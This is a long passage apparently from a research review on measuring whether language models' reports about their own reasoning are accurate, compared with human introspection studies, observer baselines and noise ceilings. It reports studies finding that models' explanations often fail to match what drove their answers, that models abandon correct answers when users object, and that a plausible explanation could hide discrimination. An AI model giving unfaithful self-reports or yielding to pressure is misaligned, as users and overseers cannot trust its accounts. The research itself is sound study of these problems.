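Kalyvas and colleagues write that listing the words first lowered the success rate. It did so compared with a version in which the model could still see its original answer in the conversation. Compared with the plain instructions, listing the words made almost no difference on average (63% against 62%), though it lowered the rate for the three largest Qwen models on both tasks.

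A high score here is much weaker evidence of self-knowledge than it seems. Changing "dull" to "engaging" would reverse almost anybody's verdict, so a model could succeed by knowing how film reviews work. The researchers also told the model which classification to aim for. To show privileged access, they would have needed to have another model edit the same reviews and find that it was worse at reversing the first model's answers, but they didn't run that comparison. A successful edit also doesn't show that every changed word mattered. If the model replaces four words and its verdict changes, one of those replacements may have been enough to change it.

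The low scores are just as hard to interpret. A model with a billion parameters may fail because it can't follow the instructions, regardless of how much information it has about its own answers.

The researchers also measured what share of the edits fell on words that human annotators had marked as evidence. It was about half for the largest models. Asking for a list of words first usually raised this share but didn't make the edits clearly better at reversing the model's answer, so the lists were closer to what a person would point to without being better guides to what the model had used.

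### Which of two inputs was enough?

*I Don't Miss You, but I Do* (Javadov, Schoess and von Wangenheim, 2026) tested newer models on a simpler question. The researchers gave two inputs at a time to ten models that can read text and images, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5. For example, a model saw a film's plot summary and its poster and named the film's genres. It also said what it would have answered with only the summary and with only the poster. The researchers then gave it each input alone and recorded its actual answers.

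Another task used a puzzle about the greatest possible flow through a network, given once as text and once as a picture. Either version contains everything needed to solve it. The table shows which input the models said would have been enough to produce their answer, and then which input would have been enough according to the test.

| Enough to give the same answer | Film genres: claimed | Film genres: tested | Network puzzle: claimed | Network puzzle: tested |
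|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the text | 48.8% | 25.5% | 6.5% | 28.7% |
| Only the image | 8.3% | 16.9% | 3.1% | 5.8% |
| Either one | 28.6% | 19.6% | 88.3% | 54.6% |
| Neither one alone | 14.3% | 38.0% | 2.1% | 10.9% |

On films, the models overstated the role of the plot summary and underestimated how often they needed both inputs. On the puzzle, they usually said that either version would do. Either version does contain enough information to solve the puzzle, but the models were often wrong about themselves because they could not read both versions equally well.

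These totals don't show how many individual reports were right, but they set an upper limit. At most 25.5% of reports could have correctly said "only the text", because that was the true answer no more often than that. Adding the smaller figure from each row gives 25.5 + 8.3 + 19.6 + 14.3 = 67.7, so no more than 68% of the reports about films can have been right. If the reports were unrelated to what the models did, about 25% would have matched by chance.

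The film task is also strict, since the models' lists of genres had to match exactly. If a model answers "drama, romance" from the summary and adds "comedy" when it also sees the poster, the summary counts as not enough. Someone who said the summary was enough would be only slightly wrong, but would still be marked wrong by this standard.

### Predicting the effect of missing information

Javadov and colleagues also gave the models one input and asked what they would answer if they had the other one too. The models rarely predicted a change. For films, the median predicted rate of change was 9.6%, but adding the missing input changed the answer in 70.1% of cases. Counting genre lists that mostly overlapped as the same answer lowered the 70.1% only to 62.9%. For the network puzzle, the predicted rate was 0% and the actual rate was 34.4%.

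The researchers conclude that models greatly underestimate the effect of missing information. This may be right, but the comparison exaggerates the size of the underestimate, because the model had to predict one specific answer without having seen the poster. Suppose the model gives a 40% probability to its answer staying the same after it sees the poster, with the other 60% spread across a dozen other lists. Its best single prediction is then its present answer, even though a change is more likely than not. A model that was in this position every time would predict no changes at all.

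The models also had to say whether their input was enough to settle the question, which avoids this problem. On films, the typical model said it wasn't enough in only 13.9% of the cases where the missing input later changed its answer. When a model did say so, its answer changed 77.6% of the time, not much more than the 70.1% for films in general. The models did better on questions about driving, where they saw the views from three of a car's six cameras. They flagged 58.6% of the cases where the other cameras changed their answer, and when a typical model said its input wasn't enough, its answer always changed. However, there were only 55 driving questions.

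The instructions probably contributed to the low numbers by telling the models that it was normal to repeat the current answer if the missing input would add nothing. When the researchers removed this remark for two of the models, the median predicted change on films rose from 10.3% to 32.0%, but the predictions were still too low in most cases.

The driving questions also came with a record of which cameras showed the evidence for the correct answer. When a model's report singled out one set of cameras, that set showed the evidence 97.3% of the time, compared with 86.9% when the tests singled out one set as enough to reproduce the model's answer. The reports therefore matched the location of the evidence more closely than the models' behaviour did. We would expect this if models answer questions about themselves by working out which information ought to matter, as Nisbett and Wilson thought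 people do.

### Comparing what drives an answer and its explanation

Another approach is to measure whether the words in a question that drive a model's answer also drive its explanation. Admoni, Amir and colleagues (2025) did this in *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* for more than 85,000 answers by two small Llama models, with five explanations for each answer.

The researchers estimated each word's influence in two ways. LIME blanks out random combinations of words 500 times and estimates how much each word contributes to the probability of the text the model wrote. Layer Integrated Gradients starts from a blank version of the question, turns it into the real one in 25 small steps, and adds up how sensitive the model is to each word along the way. They then ranked the words by their influence on the answer and by their influence on the explanation, and calculated the correlation between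 the two rankings.

The average correlations were 0.11 to 0.22 with the first method and 0.39 to 0.46 with the second. In one example, the model chose "windy" as its answer to a question about sailing. An explanation about wind filling the sails scored 0.25, and one that focused on calm seas scored 0.08.

These scores are low, but they measure what caused the model to write an explanation, not whether the explanation was true. If a prompt contained a professor's opinion that had no effect on the answer, the model might correctly explain that it disregarded the opinion. That accurate explanation would get a low score because the opinion strongly influenced it, since the model couldn't have written it if the opinion weren't in the prompt.

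The two methods also rank explanations differently. They gave the top score to the same explanation out of five only about 20% of the time, which is the rate expected by chance. Admoni and colleagues trained the models to write explanations that scored better, and for the larger model this raised the average on one set of questions from 0.18 to 0.21 by the first method. But the improvement mostly disappeared when they measured it with a different method. A model's score therefore depends heavily on how researchers define influence, and setting a pass mark on any one of these scales would be unwise.

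### Removing part of the prompt

Removing information gives a clearer answer than estimates like these. Li and colleagues had models predict how a hint would affect an answer, and chose the questions so that the hint mattered in roughly half of them.

Before it was trained on examples of its own behaviour, Qwen3-8B, like the models that saw only half of the evidence, mostly predicted that removing the hint would not change its answer. It predicted a change only 8.6% of the time. Its predictions were right in 96.4% of the cases where removing the hint made no difference, but in only 10.3% of those where it did. The training largely fixed this, and the model's score for distinguishing the two kinds of case rose from 44 to 87 out of 100.

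### Which scores can be compared?

None of these model studies gave people the same test, so there is no human score to compare with the model results on the edited reviews, the two inputs or the removed hint. The web page test, with its human score of 79%, is closest in form to Li and colleagues' task because both use a yes-or-no question about one item. But people said whether they had noticed something, while the model said whether something had made a difference. The human score also excludes unsure answers, which makes it look better.

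Only one pair of studies has asked people and models the same question. Farber's study of food choices asked people which attribute had mattered most, and Freedman and Toni's study asked language models. The models scored far higher, but they had fewer attributes to choose from and the answer was easier to guess, so the gap comes mostly from differences between the tests.

Choice experiments could provide the missing human score. Researchers could give people and models the same hundred or so cards, ask both which attributes they had ignored, and check the answers against weights fitted in the same way. They could also include an attribute, such as a sell-by date, that is the same for every option on every card and so can't have affected anyone's choice. The share of people who said they had used it would show how much of the human score comes from naming whatever sounds sensible.

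## Which human score should a model be measured against?

Even if researchers gave people and a model the same self-report test and scored both in the same way, they would still have to decide what score the model had to beat. Imagine a test in which someone answers a question about a document and then says whether one sentence changed the answer. The researchers know the truth in every case, and the sentence changed the answer in half of them. The scores in this table are invented.

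| Criterion | Score | What a model shows by beating or reaching it |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | 50% | Its reports carry some information about its answers, which may be no more than common sense. |
| Outside observer | 70% | It has information that this observer lacked, or makes better use of the same information. |
| Average person | 75% | It reports as accurately as a typical person on this test, by whatever means. |
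| Best people | 90% | It reports as accurately as people ever do on this test. |
| Ceiling | 96% | This test can't find any more errors in its reports. |

A model that scored 78% would pass three of the five. Whether that is good enough depends on what someone wants to claim about the model. If a lawyer only wants to know how often the model's reports are right, it doesn't matter whether those reports come from self-knowledge or from a good general idea of how models read contracts. If a company claims that its model knows its own reasons, the comparison with the observer matters most.

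The average human score can be so easy to match that it is not much use as a pass mark. The readers in Nisbett and Bellows's study scored −0.31 on what had affected their liking for a job applicant, so a model that reported influences at random would beat them with a score of about zero. They scored 0.94 on what had affected their judgments of the applicant's intelligence, but strangers scored 0.98, so almost anyone would do about as well.

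The top human score in a group is a flawed standard because it is partly luck. If 28 people each guessed on 40 yes-or-no questions, the luckiest would typically get about two thirds of them right. To find out whether some people really are better, researchers would have to test the top scorers again on new questions and use only the second result.

### Putting scores on one scale

A *normalised score* shows how far a score has moved from the baseline towards the ceiling:

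normalised score = (score − baseline) ÷ (ceiling − baseline)

Zero means no better than the baseline, 1 means as good as the measurements allow, and a negative score means worse than the baseline.

The gaze experiments show how much this can change a result. Kok and colleagues found an overlap of 26%. With chance at 21% and a ceiling of 66%, the normalised score is (26 − 21) ÷ (66 − 21), or 0.11. The score was 0.16 with the spotlight that followed people's gaze.

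Marti and colleagues reported two possible baselines for the same clicks and a third comparison for the order of those clicks. In the table, the ceiling is a perfect match.

| What people reported | Score | Baseline | Normalised score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Places, compared with a random search | 55.5% | 21.9% | 0.43 |
| Places, compared with another search of the same letters | 55.5% | 53.5% | 0.04 |
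| Order, compared with another search of the same letters | 0.63 | 0.11 | 0.58 |

People know a fair amount about where they looked by one baseline (0.43) and almost nothing by the other (0.04). Both baselines are valid. The first score measures how much a researcher would learn from the clicks if she knew only how many letters there were and whether the red T was among them. The second measures how much the clicks add once she knows the layout of the letters and how that person usually searches them.

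The ceiling matters much less here. Lowering it to 90% to allow for eye-tracker errors would raise the 0.43 to 0.49 and the 0.04 to 0.06.

Researchers who compare a model with people need the same kind of baseline for both. If they scored people against a random search and the model against a well-informed observer, people would look far more self-aware even if both described themselves equally well.

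The obvious baseline for a claim about self-knowledge is an outside observer. People's reports of their attribute weights get a normalised score of about 0.46 for homes and 0.37 for films, taking the paid observers in Morris and colleagues' study as the baseline and a perfect correlation as the ceiling. These scores are only a rough guide, because a rise in correlation from 0.6 to 0.7 doesn't mean the same as a rise from 0.8 to 0.9. Even so, people clearly know much more about their weights than about where they looked. A fair human score for a model is therefore the average person's normalised score on the same kind of report, rather than a single score for every kind.

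### How noise lowers the ceiling

A correlation can't reach 1 if either of the things being compared is noisy. The *reliability* of a measurement is the correlation between two separate attempts at it. If a person's reported weights bear no relation to what she reported yesterday, they can't agree closely with anything else. The limit is

highest expected correlation = √(reliability of the reports × reliability of the ground truth)

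Suppose researchers ask people twice how much each attribute counted, and the two sets of reports correlate at 0.80. They also fit weights to two separate batches of choices, and these correlate at 0.60. The product is 0.48, and its square root, 0.69, is the correlation we would expect between reported and fitted weights even if people knew their own weights perfectly. If people score 0.55, they reach about 79% of that ceiling.

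Now suppose a model is exactly as noisy as a person on each attempt. Researchers can collect ten times as many choices from it and average ten reports, each from a fresh conversation. The reliability of an average of n attempts is

n × r ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

where r is the reliability of one attempt. The 0.60 rises to 0.94 and the 0.80 to 0.98, which lifts the ceiling to 0.96. A model that also reached 79% of its ceiling would then get a raw correlation of 0.76, compared with 0.55 for people, without knowing itself any better than they do. Researchers can't easily do the same with people, who get bored and remember what they said last time.

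Noise in the reports shouldn't always lower the ceiling. A lawyer who reads one report gets whatever noise is in it, whereas noise in the ground truth affects only the researchers' measurement. For her purposes, only the ground truth's reliability should lower the ceiling, to √0.60, or about 0.77. A score of 0.55 is then 71% of the maximum.

Rerunning a model also gives a direct estimate of the ceiling. In the prediction test by Mayne and colleagues, explanations from Qwen3-32B and Google's Gemma 3 27B produced nearly identical gains, 35.6% and 34.9%. But Gemma answered more consistently across reruns, so its ceiling was 91.0%, compared with 77.8% for Qwen. As a share of the ceiling, the gain was 0.46 for Qwen and 0.38 for Gemma.

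*Strangers to Themselves* estimated a ceiling for each model on each of nine tests of behaviour, meaning the highest correlation between predicted and actual behaviour that noisy measurement would allow. In one test, models had to predict how often they would give up a correct answer in each exam subject when a user objected. Even when models could see the exact questions, their predictions correlated with their behaviour at only 0.24 on average. The typical result was 27% of the ceiling, so noisy measurement can't explain most of the shortfall.

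### Another model as the observer

The outside observer for a model can be another model that has the same facts.

In an early version of this test, from 2024, Felix Binder and colleagues trained a model to predict properties of its own answers, such as the second character it would write in reply to a prompt. They trained a second model on the same facts about the first. The first model predicted itself better than the second could, and the researchers concluded that it had privileged access.

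A model that predicts its own behaviour better than that of other models may not be introspecting. A woman who assumes that everyone shares her tastes will predict her own choices better than a stranger's, even if she never looks inward. Similarly, a model's guesses about how models behave may fit its own behaviour best because it resembles itself more than any other model.

Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, tested this explanation by comparing models that were nearly identical. They used pairs of sentences that differ in one feature, which makes one sentence grammatical and the other not. For each of 21 open models, they measured two things:

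1. how much more probable the model found one sentence than the other, which served as the ground truth
2. how strongly it preferred that sentence when they asked which was better English

Models did well by both methods, but the two methods often gave different results. Their agreement was about 0.25 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Song and colleagues tested whether language models have privileged access to their own knowledge of grammar. If a model draws on its own knowledge when asked about grammar, its answers should fit its own probabilities better than those of a very similar model. Some of the models tested differed only in the random numbers with which their training began. One model's answers fitted another's probabilities better the more alike the two models were, but there was no extra advantage when a model's answers were compared with its own probabilities. A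 second experiment, on predicting words, also gave no evidence of privileged access.

This test is very strict, perhaps too strict. When twins assign high probability to the same sentences, a report that drew on one twin's knowledge would fit the other just as well. Only the sentences on which they differ can reveal an advantage. Song and colleagues dropped the easy pairs, keeping 294 of 1,048 for this comparison, but twins may have agreed on most of the remaining pairs too. The result is better evidence against a large advantage than against a small one.

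People also disagree about what an advantage in self-prediction would mean. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey accepts that models predict themselves better than they predict other models, and thinks this is because they can access their own learned abstractions. But he doesn't think it shows that they are explicitly aware of their own processing. If he is right, Song and colleagues and Binder's team may be describing the same fact in different words.

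An observer with good information can predict a model's behaviour better than the model can, even if the observer isn't its twin. In *Strangers to Themselves*, models saw a record of how they had behaved in some situations and predicted how they would behave in others. Their predictions correlated with their behaviour at 0.19, while Claude Sonnet 4's predictions from the same records correlated at 0.28. The models were also no better at using their own records than other models' records.

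The researchers then showed models the exact test questions and varied whom they asked about.

| Who answered, and about whom | Average correlation with the model's behaviour |
|---|---|
| The model, about itself | 0.24 |
| The model, about capable AI agents in general | 0.28 |
| Other models, about themselves (averaged) | 0.35 |

With any of these observers as the baseline, the model's own normalised score is zero or negative. The last row has some advantage because averaging smooths out errors, but the middle row does not. The forecasts were about how often a model does something across many situations, so they don't show whether it can report which sentence it used in one answer.

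An observer can match a model simply because there was nothing private to know. If every model finds the same exam subjects hard, anyone who knows about models in general can predict all of them. *Strangers to Themselves* estimates how much of a model's measurable behaviour is its own:

share specific to the model = 1 − (r ÷ c)²

Here r is the correlation between the model's behaviour and the average behaviour of other models, and c is the noise ceiling. If r is 0.6 and c is 0.9, the share is 0.56. The estimates ranged from about 0.04 for exam subjects to about 0.97 for a test of whether agents follow a company's rules. A tie with an observer is almost guaranteed on the exam subjects but informative on the rules test.

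The quality of the observer can decide the result, as the baseline did for gaze. After training, the smaller Qwen model tested by Karvonen and colleagues was right about opinion hints roughly 86.5% of the time, compared with 77.5% for Claude Opus 4.8. With Opus as the baseline and 100% as the ceiling, Qwen's normalised score is 0.40. If the baseline were instead the Llama model trained on the same data as Qwen, the score would be about zero, since Llama did as well as Qwen in a separate test. The 0.40 therefore seems to measure what Qwen learned from its training data, which Opus did not have.

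### A classifier that sees only the input

The observer can also be much simpler than a language model. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) used simple classifiers that receive the words of the prompt but no information about what the model does with them.

They re-examined an experiment by Li Ji-An and colleagues, who had tested whether a model can read its own internal state.

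1. The researchers ran short sentences through Llama 3.1 8B, such as "I told my baby I loved her when she cried", and recorded the model's internal numbers.
2. They sorted the sentences into two groups according to those numbers.
3. They showed the model a set of sentences with their group labels, and had it label new ones.

The model did better than chance, but this may not show that it has access to its own state. Only that state defined the groups, but the state depends on the sentence, so the groups might also correspond to something visible in the text. Singh and colleagues trained classifiers on the numbers that stand for the words before the model's first layer processes them. Given as many examples as the model, these classifiers matched or beat it.

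A second version of the experiment defined the groups by a pattern that separates ethical from unethical actions. Singh and colleagues shuffled the ethical labels before looking for the pattern. These groups still depended on the model's internal state, so something that could read that state could in principle have learned them. But the model's accuracy dropped to nearly what it would get by always naming the larger group.

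They found the same problem in a test of whether models can report conflicts between what they know and what a prompt tells them. For example, a prompt might give evidence that the capital of France is Rome. In the original experiment, two models sorted such cases into three categories, according to how strongly their internal state favoured Paris or Rome, and got 42% to 54% right. Classifiers that were given only two names, such as "France" and "Rome", got 48% to 57%. The classifiers may have had more examples to learn from than the 30 in the models' prompts, but nothing in their input showed that there was a conflict.

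These results show that someone could get the same scores without any access to the model's state, just as strangers could match the readers' reports about intelligence. They don't prove that the models relied on the words alone.

A model's internal state follows entirely from its input and its fixed settings, so an observer with a copy of the model could run it and find out everything about that state. No self-report could be more reliable than this. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) therefore counts a process as introspection only if it is more reliable than anything an outsider could do with the same amount of computation or less. A classifier that reads a few words uses far less computation than a large language model, so it clearly falls within this limit.

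The definition excludes some correct reports. A model's *temperature* is a setting that controls how random its writing is, and a model can estimate it by writing a passage and judging how random the result looks. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) describes an experiment in which a different model, given the same prompt and passage, could infer the temperature at least as well as the model that wrote the passage. The writing model's estimate may still be useful, but it isn't evidence of privileged access.

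### Controls for injected concepts

If researchers change something inside the model and leave the prompt alone, an observer who sees only the input can't tell that anything changed. In Lindsey's main experiment, he told a Claude model that he might inject a "thought", and on some trials he added a concept, such as "bread", to its internal calculations. He then asked the model whether it detected anything.

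There is no human score for this because an experimenter can't set a particular representation in someone's brain and ask about it, as Ferrara (2026) points out in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*. The experiments are still useful because they show how many innocent explanations a good baseline has to cover.

A model might say yes to everything, so researchers include trials with no injection. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, tested two very large open models and got no false alarms in 80 such trials. On trials with an injection, Qwen3-235B reported the injection up to 54% of the time, depending on which layer they altered.

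The injection might also make a model more likely to answer yes to any question. To test this, Lederman and Mahowald asked altered models other questions that should get a no. At one setting, Qwen answered yes 29% of the time when asked whether it felt as though it had hands, and 16% of the time when asked whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. At many layers, it was also as likely to answer yes when asked whether another model had received an injection as when asked about itself. But at some layers it answered yes to the question about itself more often than to any of the others, so a general tendency to agree can't explain all of its yes answers.

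Qwen was much worse at naming the concept. It was right in at most 14% of trials at any layer, and 75% of its wrong guesses were "apple". Lederman and Mahowald conclude that models can detect that something is unusual without reliably identifying it.

Singh and colleagues doubt that the models detect injections specifically. They added trials in which they left the model's internals alone but wrote in the prompt that the model was obsessed with some concept. When the only options were "injection" and "nothing", Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B often called this an injection. When the researchers added the option of a manipulated prompt, the models still couldn't tell a manipulated prompt from an injection. So the reports may reflect a general sensitivity to anything odd. This doesn't quite show that the models lack access to their own state, since a person can know that something is wrong with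 her without knowing the cause.

Ferrara added two stricter comparisons, one with random disturbances meant to disrupt the model just as much, and one with an observer who saw only the model's visible output. These were hardly necessary, because eight open models couldn't distinguish real alterations from none at all. The chance that a real alteration got a higher detection score than a fake one was 0.5007, where guessing would give 0.5.

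A null result like this could be the fault of the test rather than the models, so Ferrara checked that a model could pass it. A model trained to report such alterations scored almost 1. In the two models where Ferrara had adjusted the strength of the alteration, a simple classifier reading their internal numbers was right 95.8% and 75.0% of the time, so the models held information that their answers didn't contain. One Qwen model always gave the same yes-or-no answer, but its stated confidence was lower after a real alteration, and scored 0.647.

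Ferrara's models had at most 15 billion parameters, while Lederman and Mahowald's had 235 and 405 billion. Size may explain why only the larger models detected anything, but the two teams also used different methods to alter the models and ask them about the alterations.

### Have AI researchers left out the observer?

In August 2026, a writer on an online forum claimed that the forum's experiments on introspection in language models never measured how well an outsider would have done. The writer thought researchers had forgotten this comparison, which had made the 1977 results so persuasive.

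This is wrong as a description of the published research. Binder's team used an outside model in 2024, and Song and colleagues used whole families of them in 2025. Earlier in 2026, Mayne and colleagues replaced models' explanations with ones written by other models, and Singh and colleagues used classifiers as observers. Karvonen and colleagues published their comparison in the same month as the forum post.

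The complaint is more justified for some kinds of experiment. The standard hint test has no observer, and neither does the study in which models edited film reviews to reverse their own verdicts. Ferrara reviewed earlier work on injected concepts and found that the observer was either a reader of the model's input or the same altered model answering about someone else. Ferrara found no independent reader of the altered model's output. Ferrara's own study did use an observer, but Ferrara describes it as the weakest version of the one the method calls for.

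None of these papers reports the same test on people, with other people observing them, so they can't show whether a model outperforms its observers by as much as people outperform theirs.

### Running a matched comparison

Researchers who want to compare a model's self-reports with people's should do the following.

1. Ask both the same question about the same material. "Did you notice this sentence?" and "Did it change your answer?" can have different true answers.
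2. Keep the delay the same. A person who reports ten minutes later has forgotten things that she could have reported at once. For a model, the nearest equivalent is other text between the answer and the report.
3. Give both their earlier answers and notes, or neither. A model that can reread its own reasoning should face people who can reread theirs.
4. Give both the same practice. A model that has seen fifty correct self-reports isn't comparable with a person who has seen none.
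5. Score both in the same way, with the same rule for unsure answers and the same number of reports averaged. Measure the noise ceiling separately for each, since it will differ.
6. Use observers who are equally well informed about the person and the model, and publish their scores.
7. Publish the spread of human scores as well as the mean. In Morris and colleagues' experiments, individuals ranged from perfect to worse than chance. If a few very low scores pull the mean down, a model that matches the mean may still be less accurate than most people. Ten runs of one model also aren't ten participants, because they show how much that model varies and nothing about how other models would do.

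## Is matching human accuracy the right requirement?

A well-matched comparison could show whether a model describes its own focus as accurately as people describe theirs, but not whether we should require it to. Some philosophers think it is unfair to ask more of a machine than of a person. Others think human accuracy is too low a standard, or that a model could meet it just by copying what people say.

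### The case for equal treatment

People are bad at telling their own gaze path from a stranger's, but nobody concludes from this that people know nothing about their own attention. Drawing that conclusion about a model because it failed the same test would be inconsistent.

We have much more evidence from other sources that people know things about themselves than that models do, but that doesn't make the test any better. Suppose, using invented numbers, that someone is 95% sure that people have a certain kind of self-knowledge and 30% sure that a model does. On a hard test, anyone who has it passes 40% of the time, and anyone who lacks it passes 5% of the time. By Bayes' rule, a failure lowers the 95% to 92% and the 30% to 21%. The model still looks much less likely to have self-knowledge, but most of that gap was there before the test. A pass would raise the model's 30% to 77%. So passing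 a test that people often fail can be good evidence that a model has a capacity, but failing it may be only weak evidence that the model lacks it.

In a related argument about decisions such as loans and bail, Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018, *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*) say that people apply a double standard to humans and machines. A loan officer may decide largely on how much she likes the applicant in the first few seconds, then give a respectable reason that nobody checks against her actual thinking. Yet a UK House of Lords committee wanted to bar AI systems from decisions with a substantial impact on someone's life unless they could give "a full and satisfactory explanation". Zerilli and colleagues think a machine should give the kind of reasons a good official gives, such as how much weight each factor had, and that the strictness of the standard should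 depend on what is at stake, not on who is deciding.

This works better for justifications than for self-reports. An appeal court can use a judge's stated reasons to assess whether her decision was justified, even if something else led her to it. But "clause 7 decided my answer" is a claim about what caused the answer. A rule that accepted any reasonable justification would also have to accept the explanation of the shopper who said her stockings had the finer knit.

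Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, object to judging models by human standards without a good reason. One mistake they describe is assuming that a model lacks an ability whenever it fails a test, when something incidental may have caused the failure. In one study, people beat language models at matching subjects with verbs in sentences full of nested clauses, but only the people had received instructions, practice and feedback. When Andrew Lampinen put a few examples in the prompt, models did as well as people or better.

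This excuse has limits in tests of self-report. Models often show better knowledge of grammar in the probabilities they assign to sentences than in their answers when researchers ask which sentence is better English. Millière and Rathkopf reasonably treat answering the question as incidental to knowing the grammar. But it can't be incidental to self-report, because the test is whether the model can put the information into words. A model fails that test if it can't say where it attended, even if its internal numbers contain the information.

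The other mistake they describe is dismissing a model's ability because its method differs from the human one. A model that adds numbers by an unfamiliar method can still add, if the method works in general. By the same reasoning, a model doesn't have to look inward the way a person does to know what it used.

In *Introspective Machines*, Cappelen and Dever (2024) argue that models might even become more reliable about themselves than people are. They reject five objections to the idea that models can introspect, including that training on human feedback distorts self-reports and that models only mimic language. They suggest that models' processing power and skill at finding patterns could give them better theories of mind than people have.

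A better theory of mind would also help an outside observer, though, so this kind of reliability wouldn't require privileged access. Cappelen and Dever could reply that, as some philosophers believe, people also understand themselves by applying a theory of mind to their own case. A model with a better theory would then be better at what people do when they introspect. That is a decent reply, but it depends on a disputed account of human introspection.

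### The case for asking more of models

Lion Air Flight 610 crashed, killing 189 people, after a faulty sensor sent the wrong angle to the aircraft's stability software and the software pushed the nose down. If the software could have explained itself as an official does, it might have said that it lowered the nose because the plane was climbing too steeply. That would have accurately described the information it used. But investigators needed to know that the designers had let the system rely heavily on a single sensor.

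Defenders of a stricter standard for machines use this case to argue that we should explain machines by their design where we can. Engineers can inspect and change a machine's design far more easily than anyone can change a brain, so they bear more responsibility for what it does. This seems right, but it supports inspecting machines rather than demanding better self-reports, since even a perfect focus report wouldn't have revealed that the sensor was broken.

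A better argument for demanding more accurate self-reports is that developers can train models to give them. Zerilli and colleagues accept that a stricter standard for machines would probably be fair if machines could do much better than people. In 2018 they thought this exception didn't apply to transparency, because as far as they knew nobody had argued that machines had more potential for it than people. Training by Li and colleagues and by Karvonen and colleagues has since provided some evidence of that potential by making models' reports about hints much more accurate. That doesn't show that training can make self-reports accurate in general. But where such training works, a developer who skips it can't excuse a model's poor reports by saying that people do badly too.

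A single model's errors may also be more concentrated than those of many people. Suppose 1,000 lawyers each read 100 leases and misreport the reason for their advice in 5% of cases. Their 5,000 wrong reports would be scattered across many kinds of leases and mistakes. A single model that read all 100,000 leases with the same error rate would also give 5,000 wrong reports, but they might all be about the same clause. Every tenant with that clause would then get the same wrong explanation, and asking the model again wouldn't help.

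Zerilli and colleagues reply that people can have this kind of reach too, since a supreme court's ruling binds a whole country. They say that wide reach simply means high stakes, which call for a strict standard whoever is deciding. In practice, this gives the critics most of what they want for any widely used model. (Repetition also has an advantage, because an error that a model makes 5,000 times is easier to find and correct than 5,000 different ones.)

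Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, accepts that people are as opaque as Zerilli and colleagues say, but argues that people's hidden processes are at least stable, similar from person to person, and fairly safe. Auditors know what kinds of prejudice to look for in a loan officer, but a model might discriminate in ways nobody has thought of, and a plausible explanation would help to hide the discrimination. If Hill is right, average accuracy can be a misleading standard, because a model could match the human average by correctly reporting ordinary influences such as income and still miss an unusual one that an auditor most needs to know about.

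### Could a model just be copying people?

Language models learn from human writing, including people's explanations of their own choices. For this reason, *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (2025) warns against taking models' compelling displays of self-awareness at face value. If people who choose the right-most stockings write that the knit was finer, a model that has learned to predict what people write will produce the same explanation.

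In Nisbett and Bellows's study, strangers' guesses matched the readers' reports even where the reports were wrong. A model that had learned the common-sense ideas behind those guesses could be as accurate as the readers without any information about itself. So a model that makes the same mistakes as people may well be imitating them rather than introspecting as they do.

But imitation produces human accuracy only if the same things influence the model and people. In the table's invented example, people and a model judge whether a tenant owes a penalty. The imitator is a model that says whatever people usually say.

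| Possible influence | Changes people's answers | People say it does | Changes the model's answers | The imitator says it does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The clause on notice periods | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Which option comes last | Yes | No | No | No |
| A sad story about the tenant | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| A formatting tag | No | No | Yes | No |

People are right about themselves on three of the four influences, and the imitator is right on two. Only the story and the tag make the imitation detectable, because the model doesn't respond to them the way people say they themselves do. If all four had influenced the model exactly as they influence people, the imitator would have matched people perfectly, with three out of four correct. A test for imitation therefore needs influences that common sense gets wrong about the model. Random attribute weights work well because no human explanation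 could reveal them.

Researchers can also change the model and see whether its reports change too. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues modified a model's behaviour and found that it then predicted the new behaviour. If the model only repeated what people say about themselves, its predictions should not have changed. However, the modification may also have taught the model a description of its new behaviour, and *Looking Inward* reports that the method failed on more complex tasks.

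Comșa and Shanahan asked Gemini to estimate its temperature, a randomness setting that people don't have. It usually denied having one and sometimes confused it with body temperature. They then had it write a sentence about elephants before judging. At a low setting, it wrote "Elephants are the largest land animals on Earth" and correctly judged the setting to be low. At a high setting, it wrote about hordes stampeding for love and correctly judged the setting to be high. Comșa and Shanahan count this as a minimal kind of introspection because the setting affected the sentence and the sentence affected the report. They chose these examples to illustrate an idea and did not measure how often the model was right. The examples make it unlikely that the model was copying human self-reports, but they aren't evidence of privileged access.

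In *Introspection in LLMs*, Ackerman proposes having models show what they know about themselves through arbitrary actions, as researchers do with animals. For example, a model could earn points by choosing box A if the first of two documents had decided its answer and box B if the second had. Nobody has written about which box to choose, so the model can't copy the choice from existing text. It could still guess which document *ought* to have mattered, so the test would also need cases where the less relevant document decided the answer.

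*Skepticism about introspection in LLMs*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that ordinary training puts little pressure on a model to develop introspection, which would be a reason to expect imitation instead. In the first stage, a model learns to predict text that others wrote, so a good model of people is more useful to it than a good model of itself. In the next stage, it learns which replies people like. The argument is weaker for the stage in which a model practises on problems with checkable answers, because there it learns from its own attempts. According to the essay, self-knowledge might be useful at that stage, but this probably would not produce a general ability to introspect.

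One commenter on the essay calls learning from human self-reports "training in acting", but adds that if a model's processes were similar enough to a person's, looking inward might be the most direct way to learn to imitate those reports. A model that copies how people talk about their minds could still have something of its own to report. Children presumably learn to talk about their feelings partly by copying adults.

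### Trained models and untrained people

The highest model scores in this area mostly come from models trained for the task, while almost all the human scores come from people with no training in introspection. Morris (2025), who also led the experiments on rental homes, argues in *Invisible Gorillas in the Mind* that people might do better with practice. On this view, people miss much of their own thinking because they are attending to something else, just as viewers of the ball game miss the gorilla. If so, testing only untrained people doesn't show how accurate human introspection can become.

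Morris describes some suggestive evidence. In one set of studies, people told to attend to their implicit attitudes became able to report them fairly accurately, as measured by a later test. In another, feedback on how well people's confidence matched their accuracy in a visual task also improved their confidence judgments in a memory task. People who had long guided interviews about their own experience also showed less choice blindness. But Morris calls the evidence very limited, and none of it rules out that people had become better at guessing about themselves. The interviews are also slow, often taking over half an hour to describe a single moment.

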